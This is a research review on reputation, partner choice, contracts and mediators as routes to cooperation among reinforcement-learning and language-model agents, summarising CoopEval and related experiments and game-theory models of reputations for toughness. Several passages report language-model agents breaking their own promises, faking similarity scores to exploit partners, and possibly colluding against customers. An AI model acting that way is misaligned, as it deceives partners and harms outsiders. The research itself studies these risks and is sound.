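The strongest evidence against this view comes from *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023). Dasgupta and Musolesi studied groups of five Q-learning agents over 2,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 20 times. In the groups with partner choice, every agent chose a partner for the next ten rounds at the start of each episode, using a public image score that punishing could also change.

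After each round, agents could also punish either their own partner (direct punishment) or an agent from a game they were not in (third-party punishment). Punishment took 3 points from the target. It raised the punisher's reputation by 2 if the target had defected and lowered it by 3 if the target had cooperated. The punisher lost 10 points, but if the target was a defector it got back 7 under one scheme, a net loss of 3, or 12 under the other, a net gain of 2.

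The six populations used direct punishment, third-party punishment or both, each with and without partner choice. When an agent lost 3 points for punishing a defector, none of the populations learned to punish and all of them ended in defection. When it gained 2 points, all six came to cooperate. So whether a group cooperated depended on the reward for punishing, not on partner choice. Agents did not learn to accept the loss from punishing, although they were expected to because a better reputation would attract better partners.

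Partner choice had smaller effects in the groups where agents gained reward by punishing. With direct punishment, it raised cooperation somewhat and smoothed out cycles of free-riding and punishment, though about 10% of agents remained defectors. Combining partner choice with direct punishment also produced the highest total reward, because these agents ended up punishing least. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation, but agents never stopped punishing cooperators, which lowered everyone's reward. Adding partner choice to third-party punishment slightly slowed learning.

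Dasgupta and Musolesi also removed both punishment and partner choice, leaving agents with only reputations and past moves. These groups collapsed into defection as well. This part of their evidence supports the partner-choice view because it suggests that such information is of little use to learning agents that can't act on it by choosing partners or punishing.

One likely reason partner choice failed here but worked for Leung and Turrini is that victims could not refuse or leave. A defector could pick a cooperator, which then had to play it for ten rounds. Defectors lost only the extra games that others would have invited them to. Anastassacos and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in 2019, when small groups of cooperators sometimes found each other while exploitation continued elsewhere, and they expected a right to refuse to solve it. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents also kept making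 random punishment decisions a fifth of the time, and no group had partner choice without punishment. Their result therefore counts against partner choice without a right to refuse or leave, and less clearly against partner choice in general.

### Scarce partners, costly exits and newcomers

Leaving a defector helps an agent only if its next partner is more likely to cooperate. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) expresses this as a condition that a population has to meet. In its model, an agent's probability of cooperating is the same whoever its partner is, and gradually changes as the agent learns. An agent that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b.

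Consider an episode of two rounds under Out-for-Tat. An agent that defects in round one always gets a new partner, who cooperates at the population's average rate. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and partners that cooperated once are more likely than average to do so again. The expected cooperation of its second-round partner is higher by exactly the variance of cooperation rates in the population. Cooperating therefore gains the agent b times that variance, at a cost of c in each of the two rounds, and learning favours cooperation when

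b × variance > 2c.

If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and an agent gains nothing by keeping a partner. The variance is largest, at one quarter, when half the agents always cooperate and half never do, so the condition can hold only if b is more than 8c. (The paper gives the weaker requirement b > 4c.) With b = 3 and c = 0.1, as in the paper's simulations, the variance must exceed about 0.067. A population whose cooperation rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a variance of 0.083, which is enough. Longer episodes relax the condition, because a good partner is then worth more.

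The opposite rule, under which partners stay together only if both defected, works equally well over two rounds. It keeps defectors paired with each other, which lowers the payoff from defecting by as much as Out-for-Tat raises the payoff from cooperating. If agents always stay or always leave, they all end up defecting in this model, because neither rule gives cooperators better partners than defectors get.

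This seems to make partner choice useless in a population of uniform defectors. Russell and colleagues reply that learning can create the differences. In their simulations, all agents started with a 50% chance of cooperating. When they learned fast enough, luck led some to cooperate more than others, and a cluster of cooperators formed. Defectors survived too, so partner choice limited defection without eliminating it. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2016) reports the same kind of coexistence in an experiment and in theory.

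The argument also assumes that agents lose little by leaving. If leaving means several rounds without income, a victim may do better by staying with a partner that defects or makes threats. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, a study from the 1990s, notes that either cooperators or defectors can benefit from partner choice, depending partly on the penalties for rejected offers and for not playing. A penalty for searching can even help cooperators if others keep rejecting defectors, because defectors then search longer. One reply is to make sitting out more attractive. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022), a small payoff for opting out is enough for almost full cooperation, provided that agents opt out in response to what their partners did.

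Newcomers are harder to deal with. A defector known to everyone else can still exploit agents that have just arrived, and a defector that moves to a new group arrives with no record. Both raise p. Priklopil, Chatterjee and Nowak (2017) studied suspicious agents, which refuse any partner whose type they don't know, and concluded that suspicion combined with the freedom to opt out helps cooperation. But suspicious agents also turn away honest newcomers. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), learning agents that knew nothing about a new partner instead learned to stay through the first interactions whatever happened, and only then to leave defectors. This trial period lets a partnership recover from a bad start, but it also gives a determined defector a few more rounds with each victim.

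### Do language-model agents fear losing a partner?

There is much less evidence on partner choice among language-model agents. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with partners that the experimenter shuffles. This tests whether a lasting relationship affects the models' behavior, though nobody chooses a partner. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones.

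Most of the models behaved differently. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners were shuffled, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, Llama's rose, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. An agent that cooperates just as much with a partner it is about to lose is not cooperating to keep that partner. An experiment that lets such models choose partners therefore also needs a comparison group that cannot choose. Partner choice could still protect these models, since an agent that cooperates with everyone benefits from being able to leave a defector.

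## The view that reputation is weak without enforceable agreements

An agent that cooperates to protect its reputation relies on other agents to reward it later. If it expects them to defect whatever it does, it should defect too, however complete the records are. An enforceable agreement can remove this dependence by making a defector pay its partner a fine large enough that cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does. Sceptics conclude that reputation will achieve little among selfish agents unless they can also make enforceable agreements.

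The best evidence for this view is CoopEval, in which Tewolde and colleagues tested the same language models in the same games with reputation, repeated play, mediators and contracts. Contracts came closest to full cooperation, and reputation came last.

### How mediators and contracts work

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. Everyone knows in advance what it will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects if only one does. With the payoffs from the opening section, this gives:

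| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

An agent that delegates never earns less than it would by defecting, and it earns more if the other agent delegates too.

Agents can still refuse a badly designed mediator. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside reinforcement-learning agents. When they trained it only to maximise total reward, agents sometimes refused to delegate because its plans did not suit them or because they could exploit agents that had delegated. The researchers solved this by also training the mediator to make delegating worthwhile for each agent.

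A contract changes the payoffs instead. In CoopEval, a contract sets a payment for each action and takes effect only if every player signs. For example, a contract between two agents might require a defector to pay the other player 2 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does. Any fine above 1 would have worked. Selfish agents have a reason to sign, because each can expect 2 points with the contract and 1 without it. Since both then cooperate, neither pays the fine.

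Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) developed this idea for reinforcement-learning agents in *Get It in Writing*. In the game Clean Up, for example, an agent that wants apples can offer another agent some of its reward for each polluted square of river the other cleans. The paper proves that if one agent can propose any contract from a rich enough set, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total reward.

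An enforceable contract can end mutual defection, but the agent that proposes it keeps the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that refuses to sign can expect 1 point. The proposer can therefore add a signing fee that leaves its partner with 1 point, no better off than before, and keep the other 3.

### Four mechanisms with the same guarantee

In theory, reputation should be able to sustain cooperation as contracts do. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to a bad equilibrium such as mutual defection. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

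The proofs rely on a threat to return to the bad equilibrium after a defection, as in the opening section's donation game. A mediator's rule for lone delegators carries out this threat, as do a contract's payments. The reputation proof uses a version of simple standing, the rule that excuses defecting against a bad partner. To apply it, agents need to know about their partners' earlier partners, those agents' partners, and so on without limit.

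The agents in CoopEval saw only the last three rounds, and the guarantee is weaker when the record is limited. Cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, but the threat to punish a defector may not be credible.

The incentives to cooperate were still ample. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point immediately. If partners respond by defecting for the next three rounds, the agent loses 1 point in each. With a 0.8 chance of continuing after every round, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points.

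Universal defection also remains an equilibrium with contracts, because every agent can refuse to sign. The experiment therefore tests whether language models find the cooperative outcome.

### The experiment

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They count these as six models, all from 2024 or 2025 and now superseded. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels, so that the models would not simply recognise a famous game. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played three other social dilemmas:

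- **Public goods game.** Each of three players keeps 1 point or contributes it. Contributions grow by half, and all three players share them equally. A contributor gets back only half a point from its own contribution.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
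- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same moment whether to share the proceeds. If the investor trusts and the partner shares, each gets 10. If neither does, each gets 4. A partner that keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

Every model played with every other model and with copies of itself, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. Agents kept the same partners under repetition but got new partners at random each round under reputation. One version of the reputation condition, Reputation−, showed them each partner's own recent games. The other, Reputation+, also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, and so on back through the chain of earlier partners.

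For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design. The agents then voted, approving as many designs as they liked, and played under the winning design.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (the payoff if all agents defect) to 1 (the payoff if all cooperate). The last column shows the average after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

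| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
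| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On average, contracts were more than twice as effective as either form of reputation, but the effect of reputation varied greatly between games. Reputation helped in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, but in the traveller's dilemma payoffs were slightly lower with it than with no mechanism.

Reputation did better than contracts in a fifth game, the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues included as a check. The stag hunt is not a social dilemma, because an agent does best by cooperating if its partner will cooperate too. Agents averaged 3.7 out of a possible 5 points with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. So the models could use a partner's record when they had nothing to gain by cheating a cooperator, but they had much more trouble when cheating would benefit them.

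In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, the models other than Gemini defected or undercut between 50% and 100% of the time, so many agents entered the second round with a bad record. The models then punished partners that had defected in the previous round, defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time.

Contracts were easier because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. Mediation was difficult mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to a good mediator.

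In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in how easily a model can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, a model has to interpret a history, use it to predict what others will do, and work out a response. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Under reputation, 58% of it mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism.

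### More information, less cooperation

Agents with the fuller records in Reputation+ did worse in all four social dilemmas. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of indirect reciprocity, under which fuller records should help agents tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. They report that cooperation through reputation was higher with shorter records and, contrary to the theory, with a lower chance of another round.

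| | Repetition | Reputation− | Reputation+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting: 3 rounds visible, 0.8 chance of another | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 2 rounds visible | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 4 rounds visible | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 chance of another round | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 chance of another round | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

These trends are weak. Increasing the number of visible rounds from three to four did not reduce cooperation, and only Reputation− declined steadily as future rounds became more likely. The main setting also gave the lowest result for repetition, which the researchers consider insensitive to both changes, so some of the variation is probably chance. Reputation scored well below repetition at every setting, but its score of 0.36 to 0.41 in the main experiment may be slightly low.

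Stronger evidence shows that a long history can harm cooperation when partners stay the same. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play together for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, in four games. Longer visible histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80.

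The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real record with an equally long record of invented cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. They think a single defection stays visible for many rounds and keeps provoking retaliation. The same could happen with reputation, where every new partner sees the defection, but their experiment did not test this among strangers. CoopEval's records of two to four rounds are also too short for much of this effect to appear.

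Oddly, models in CoopEval's reputation conditions cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record yet. They punished defection but did not reward cooperation, which gives a selfish agent little reason to build a good reputation. The difference may partly reflect timing, because agents had no record only at the start of play, before anyone had seen a defection. The models may have become less trusting of everyone as the game went on.

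### Does cooperation require enforcement?

The results for repeated play are evidence against the strongest form of the sceptics' view. Repeated play involves no binding agreement, yet it achieved 0.59 on average and 0.99 after selection, practically the same as contracts. Language models can therefore sustain cooperation through the threat of future defection alone, at least with a partner they keep meeting, though they had difficulty when partners changed.

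Tewolde and colleagues could not run the selection test for reputation because each agent met a changing mixture of partners and its payoff depended on the whole group. For the other mechanisms, they knew what each model earned against every other, so they could calculate how payoffs would change as some models became more common. Selection raised the average by 0.2 to 0.4 for the mechanisms they could test, partly by removing weaker models such as GPT-4o, but it is unknown whether reputation would have caught up.

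Mediation and contracts also had an advantage in the comparison that was unrelated to enforcement, because agents proposed and voted on a design before they played. Under reputation, they had no chance to agree on what deserved a good reputation or how to treat agents with a bad one. Tewolde acknowledges that this may have made reputation less effective, and regards the ranking as a starting point rather than a general conclusion about the mechanisms. In Zhu and colleagues' ALIGN, where reputation led to much more cooperation, agents could praise or condemn others' actions in public messages.

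In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) got models to cooperate without enforcement by telling them how similar their decisions were to their partner's, as a percentage. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice may reason that if it cooperates, its partner will too. They first confirmed that eight models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, almost always defected in a single prisoner's dilemma. When told that they were highly similar to their partner, most of the models cooperated every time.

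Kundu and colleagues then calculated similarity from the models' answers to test questions. Average payoffs ranged from 0.02 to 0.80 on CoopEval's scale, depending on the questions and the method. They rank the best versions alongside contracts, but they compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the best version scored slightly higher than repetition but lower than mediation and contracts. Most versions scored higher than reputation.

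This kind of cooperation is easy to exploit because a defector could fake a high similarity score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the prompt said that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls.

### Who enforces the contract, and who gains from it

The software in CoopEval enforces contracts automatically. It tracks every action and transfers the points, so no agent can hide a defection or refuse to pay. Outside a simulation, someone has to check what the agents did and be able to collect the fine. A marketplace, for example, can enforce agreements by taking a deposit from sellers and keeping it if they cheat. Reputation needs only reliable information and agents willing to act on it, so it may be the only option for agents with no common authority.

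Payments also have to be worth as much to the recipient as to the payer. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item with sentimental value to the payer, which is worth less to the recipient. Mediation avoids this problem because it involves no payments, but agents have to trust the mediator to play as announced.

In a separate experiment, language models earned more when they could sign enforceable contracts as well as make promises. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a board game where two players often need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. Players could promise to use their own chips for some of their partner's later moves. On average, they failed to keep 32% of these promises, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged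 from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. When players could also sign contracts that the game's software carried out, their joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

The wording of the contract also mattered. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract written as code. When another language model interpreted the players' negotiation instead, the figure fell to 46%. Players with these looser contracts made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often explaining that the contract already covered those trades.

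Wyse and colleagues paired each model only with a copy of itself, usually for one game per board, and included no reputation condition. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced contracts outperform bare promises, but it does not test whether contracts outperform promises backed by a public record.

Enforcement doesn't prevent exploitation either. In CoopEval's public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point each agent gets if everyone defects. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everyone contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. They ran each combination of models only three times, so the uncertainty is large (about 0.6 points for Claude), and they base their main conclusions on averages over many combinations.

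Bargaining power also affects the terms. On some of Wyse and colleagues' boards, one player could reach the goal alone while the other needed help. When the players negotiated over the 20 points that each would earn for finishing, the stronger player gained an average of 7.4 points from contracts where it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An enforceable agreement can lock in the results of this kind of hard bargaining.

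### What Tewolde and colleagues want to study next

Tewolde and colleagues want to know why language models are poor at indirect reciprocity and how to make them better at it. They propose testing reputation systems with explicit social norms that tell agents what counts as good or bad conduct. If such a system worked nearly as well as contracts, reputation's weakness in CoopEval would be due to how reputations were presented rather than to the lack of enforcement. They also want to test longer games and agents trained or equipped for a particular purpose.

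Tewolde also asks who benefits, since a mechanism that raises the average payoff might still let stronger agents exploit weaker ones, and agents that cooperate with each other might collude against customers or other outsiders. He plans to test the mechanisms against deceptive opponents and in more realistic settings such as markets. He also proposes publishing a "mechanism card" for each design, listing its requirements, theoretical guarantees, performance and observed safety failures.

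## The view that a reputation for toughness pays

A record of bad conduct can make partners treat an agent better if the agent makes threats or extreme demands, because partners give in sooner to an agent that has never backed down. The views described so far all assume that such a record makes partners treat an agent worse. If toughness does pay in this way, longer memories and wider gossip may help agents that bully as much as they hurt agents that cheat. The argument comes from economics and game theory, and the main works behind it are studies of ideal players, simulated populations and people, not of trained agents or language models.

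### The same record in two games

If everyone knows that an agent always defects, its partner in the opening section's prisoner's dilemma does best to defect too, earning 1 instead of 0. By acting in its own interest, the partner also punishes the known defector, which earns only 1, whereas two cooperators would earn 2 each.

The game of chicken has different payoffs:

| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
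|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Stand firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If everyone knows that an agent never yields, a partner that cannot leave gets 2 by yielding and 1 by standing firm. So the partner yields, and the tough agent earns 4 instead of the 3 it would get if both yielded. The agent's record doesn't have to be very reliable, because yielding is the better choice whenever the partner thinks the agent is more than 50% likely to stand firm.

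Now suppose that some partners can leave. A partner that leaves gets 2.5, and the agent it deserts gets 1. Leaving a tough agent is better than yielding to it (2.5 against 2), but staying with an agent that also yields is better still (3). If a share x of partners can leave, a tough agent earns on average

4(1 − x) + x = 4 − 3x.

This is less than 3 once more than a third of partners can leave, and toughness then stops paying.

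The threshold depends on what each side gets when a partner leaves. If partners got less than 2 by leaving, they would yield instead. If a deserted agent got 2 instead of 1, a tough agent would do better than a yielding one as long as fewer than half of all partners could leave. The comparison also assumes that an agent willing to yield gets 3, but a partner that expects it to yield could stand firm, and the agent would then get only 2. Against such partners, toughness does better as long as fewer than two thirds of them can leave.

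When two agents with tough records meet and neither can leave, both stand firm and get 1 each, the worst result in the game. Either could get 2 by backing down, but that would damage the record that gets it 4 against agents who yield. Tough agents therefore do worse as their share of the population grows. If a share t of agents is tough and nobody can leave, a tough agent averages 4 − 3t and a yielding one 3 − t, so tough agents do better as long as they make up less than half of the population. When exactly half are tough, both kinds average 2.5, though everyone would get 3 if they all yielded.

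### How a small doubt makes a threat believable

The example assumes that the tough agent really never yields. But carrying out a threat usually hurts the agent that made it, so others have reason to doubt that a selfish agent would do it.

Economists have studied this question through a game about a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, one after another. Each competitor sees what happened in the earlier towns and then decides whether to enter. If it enters, the store can share the market or start a price war. The following payoffs fit the model:

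| | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | −0.5 | −1 |

The store would like to fight early competitors to scare off later ones. The game theorist Reinhard Selten pointed out that this cannot work if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of towns. The store has no reason to fight in the last town, so fighting in the second-to-last town would deter no one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a donation game with a known last round.

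Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a tiny doubt reverses this conclusion. If competitors think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store actually gains from fighting, an ordinary store can fight to pass for a tough one.

A competitor gains 0.5 if the store shares and loses 0.5 if it fights, so it enters only if it thinks a fight is no more than 50% likely. Because a tough store always fights, a fight after such an entry at least doubles the estimated chance that the store is tough. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would take that chance above 100%, so at most ten competitors can find it worthwhile to enter. With more than ten towns to go, the store would be certain to fight, so competitors stay out and the store collects 2 in every town.

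The threat weakens only near the end. If competitors initially put the chance that the store is tough at one in ten, they stay out until three towns are left. An ordinary store would then fight only a third of the time, so the overall chance of a fight is 40% and the next competitor enters. If the store fights, the following competitor puts the chance that it is tough at one in four and is indifferent about entering. If the store shares the market even once, everyone knows it is ordinary and all later competitors enter. Kreps and Wilson accept that they made reputation easy to destroy, and think this fragility is part of what makes it powerful.

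A store that discounts the future loses 1 now by fighting and gains 2 in each later town, so fighting is worthwhile in a long series if γ is at least one third. The same threshold applies to helping in the opening section's donation game, where c = 1 and b = 3. Caring about the future therefore gives an agent reason to build a reputation for toughness as well as one for helping, so it does not make the agent benign.

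*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached a similar result by making competitors uncertain about something different. In its model, an ordinary firm loses money on each fight, but competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. Fighting an early competitor still pays overall because it deters later ones. With only one potential competitor, the firm would have no later market to protect and would share.

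In this model, fights become very rare as the doubts shrink, but the threat still keeps competitors out. A researcher who counted only fights would therefore miss most of the coercion. Any public log of agents' actions has the same problem, because when an agent gives in before a threat is carried out, there is no fight to record.

The chain store also differs from the bully in chicken because it earns most when the other party stays away. A competitor with a good alternative elsewhere is easier to scare off. In chicken, a bully earns 3 points less if its partner leaves than if its partner yields. Partner choice therefore restrains a bully only if the bully needs its partners.

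How much these models support the view depends on which doubts people have. The models explain how a small doubt can grow into a powerful reputation, but they don't predict whether that reputation will be for toughness or cooperation. If partners thought an agent might be unusually kind, it might imitate kindness for the same reason that the store imitates toughness. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt, and game theory doesn't determine which one to choose.

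### When both sides pretend to be stubborn

The store deters competitors easily partly because each has only one market at stake. A competitor that plays only once has little reason to fight for a reputation, and a weak one nearly always stays out. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson had the store face the same competitor repeatedly, and gave that competitor a chance of being tough too. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and they play a long game of chicken. Even if neither is tough, they may keep fighting at a loss, each with a small chance of giving in at any moment.

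Bargaining shows the same contrast. In the opening section, two agents had ten units to divide and one insisted on nine. If only that agent might be truly stubborn, and offers follow quickly, the other accepts its terms almost immediately. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) extends this result, from the game theorist Roger Myerson, to the case where either agent might be stubborn.

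In their model, each side has some chance of being a type that demands a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary, rational agent pretends to be this type. If it offers a compromise, it reveals that it was bluffing, and an opponent that might still be stubborn can then hold out for its full demand. Offering a compromise is therefore about as bad as surrendering. Levin (2006) explains in *Bargaining and Reputation*, lecture notes on the model, that neither side wants to reveal that it is rational because this amounts to admitting defeat, so each waits for the other to give in.

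To see why the wait is long, suppose both agents demand nine units and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by about 10%. An agent that gives in now gets one unit, so it loses about 0.1 by waiting another round. If the other agent gives in, the waiting agent gets nine units instead of one, a gain of eight. The expected gain from waiting equals this loss when the other agent has a 1.25% chance of giving in each round, because 0.0125 × 8 = 0.1. An agent would keep waiting if the chance were higher and give in at once if it were lower, so in equilibrium each side gives in at this rate, and the first surrender takes about 40 rounds on average.

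By then, little of the value is left. Each ordinary agent can expect only one unit from the contest, the same as if it had surrendered at the start, and delay destroys the other eight. More generally, when two equally placed agents each demand a share α of the total, delay destroys a fraction greater than 2α − 1 of it.

As the rounds pass without a surrender, each agent becomes more convinced that the other is truly stubborn. If each had a 1% chance of being stubborn at the start, every ordinary agent would have given in by about round 370. Only pairs in which both agents are stubborn would remain, about one in 10,000, and they would never agree. Nearly all the waste therefore comes from ordinary agents imitating stubborn ones.

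Making stubborn agents rarer does not help if nine is the only demand that ordinary agents can imitate. It does help if they can imitate a range of demands, because moderate demands have an advantage. An agent that asks for less leaves its opponent more to gain by settling, so the opponent finds waiting more expensive. Abreu and Gul find that as stubborn types of many kinds become very rare, delay disappears and the division depends on patience. If rᵢ and rⱼ are the rates at which two agents discount delay, agent i gets a share of

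rⱼ / (rᵢ + rⱼ).

Two equally patient agents split the ten units evenly, while an agent that discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets a third of the total. Two reputations for toughness can therefore offset each other and leave an even split, which is a serious objection to the view that toughness generally pays.

In later work, this favourable result depends on what the parties know about each other. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, study a buyer who does not know the seller's production cost. Even when stubborn types are very rare, long delays remain if the possible costs are far enough apart and a low cost is likely enough. In Sanktjohanser's *Optimally stubborn*, any feasible payoff can occur in equilibrium when stubborn types are rare. When they are common, the parties either agree immediately or delay for a long time.

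Being able to leave changes bargaining much as it changes chicken. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, show that if leaving is better than accepting the stubborn demand, ordinary bargainers reveal that they are not stubborn as soon as they can. In the ten-unit example, an agent that can get two units elsewhere will never accept the one unit left by a demand for nine, so imitating that demand wins nothing. A similar result holds when only one side can leave, or when the exit becomes available later.

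*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) models a seller facing a buyer whose valuation and outside option are private. As committed bargainers become very rare, the buyer either accepts the seller's price immediately or leaves. The price stays below the larger of the buyer's lowest possible outside option and half its lowest possible valuation.

People behave partly as these models predict. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory with some stubborn players built in, and their subjects imitated them. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, found that giving people an exit reduced imitation and led to timely agreements, but only when they shared an idea of what counted as stubborn. The exit did not make people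 better off overall, because they used it too often. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen attribute this to a preference for fairness, which may lead people to walk away from profitable deals.

### When a record of refusing brings fair offers

A reputation for firmness can also protect the weaker party. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) studies a game in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder that plays once should accept any offer above zero, so the proposer can keep nearly everything. But when people play, most proposers offer 40% to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%.

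In the simulation, each of 100 players had a maximum offer and a minimum it would accept. In each generation they played about 50 rounds in each role, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring, which inherited their strategies with small random changes. Some fraction of the population learned of each accepted offer. A proposer then offered the smaller of its own maximum and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, it offered slightly less to test whether the responder would accept.

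When nobody learned about past deals, both the offers and the minimums players would accept fell close to zero. As more players learned about each deal, both rose to nearly half the sum. Refusing a low offer loses money at the time, but accepting it leads others to make more low offers.

A simpler version with only a high and a low offer explains the change. When proposers have no information about responders, players that make high offers but accept any offer do as well among fair players as the fair players do. They spread by chance, and players that make low offers then exploit them. Unconditional helpers undermined cooperation in Nowak and Sigmund's image-scoring simulations in the same way. Once proposers can sometimes identify players that accept any offer and offer them less, players that insist on a fair share have an advantage over them.

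Fair players still have to be common enough at the start to take over. If the high offer is 40% and what proposers learn reduces their average offer to soft responders by ten percentage points, fair players competing against players that offer and accept the low amount must start at more than 30% of the population. Nowak and colleagues argue that random changes in strategy will favour the fair outcome in the long run, because it is easier to reach than the selfish one.

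However, the even split also depends on the model's rule that a player must keep at least as much when proposing as it insists on when responding. A player that insists on 70% as a responder must therefore offer 30% or less as a proposer, so two such players would refuse each other's offers. Without this rule, full information lets responders hold out for almost the whole sum. Nowak and colleagues consider that case perhaps unrealistic, but it means that responders benefit from a reputation for firmness even when the resulting split is unfair.

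The contrast with the chain store comes partly from who holds the record. In the ultimatum game, the record belongs to the responder, who would otherwise get almost nothing, and every player is a responder half of the time. In the chain-store game, only the store meets enough opponents to build a reputation, so publicity adds to the power of the side that already has more at stake. (A public audience is not essential, since Kreps and Wilson get the same result when the store repeatedly meets one competitor whose payoffs it knows, and an agent may likewise extort a single partner that learns.)

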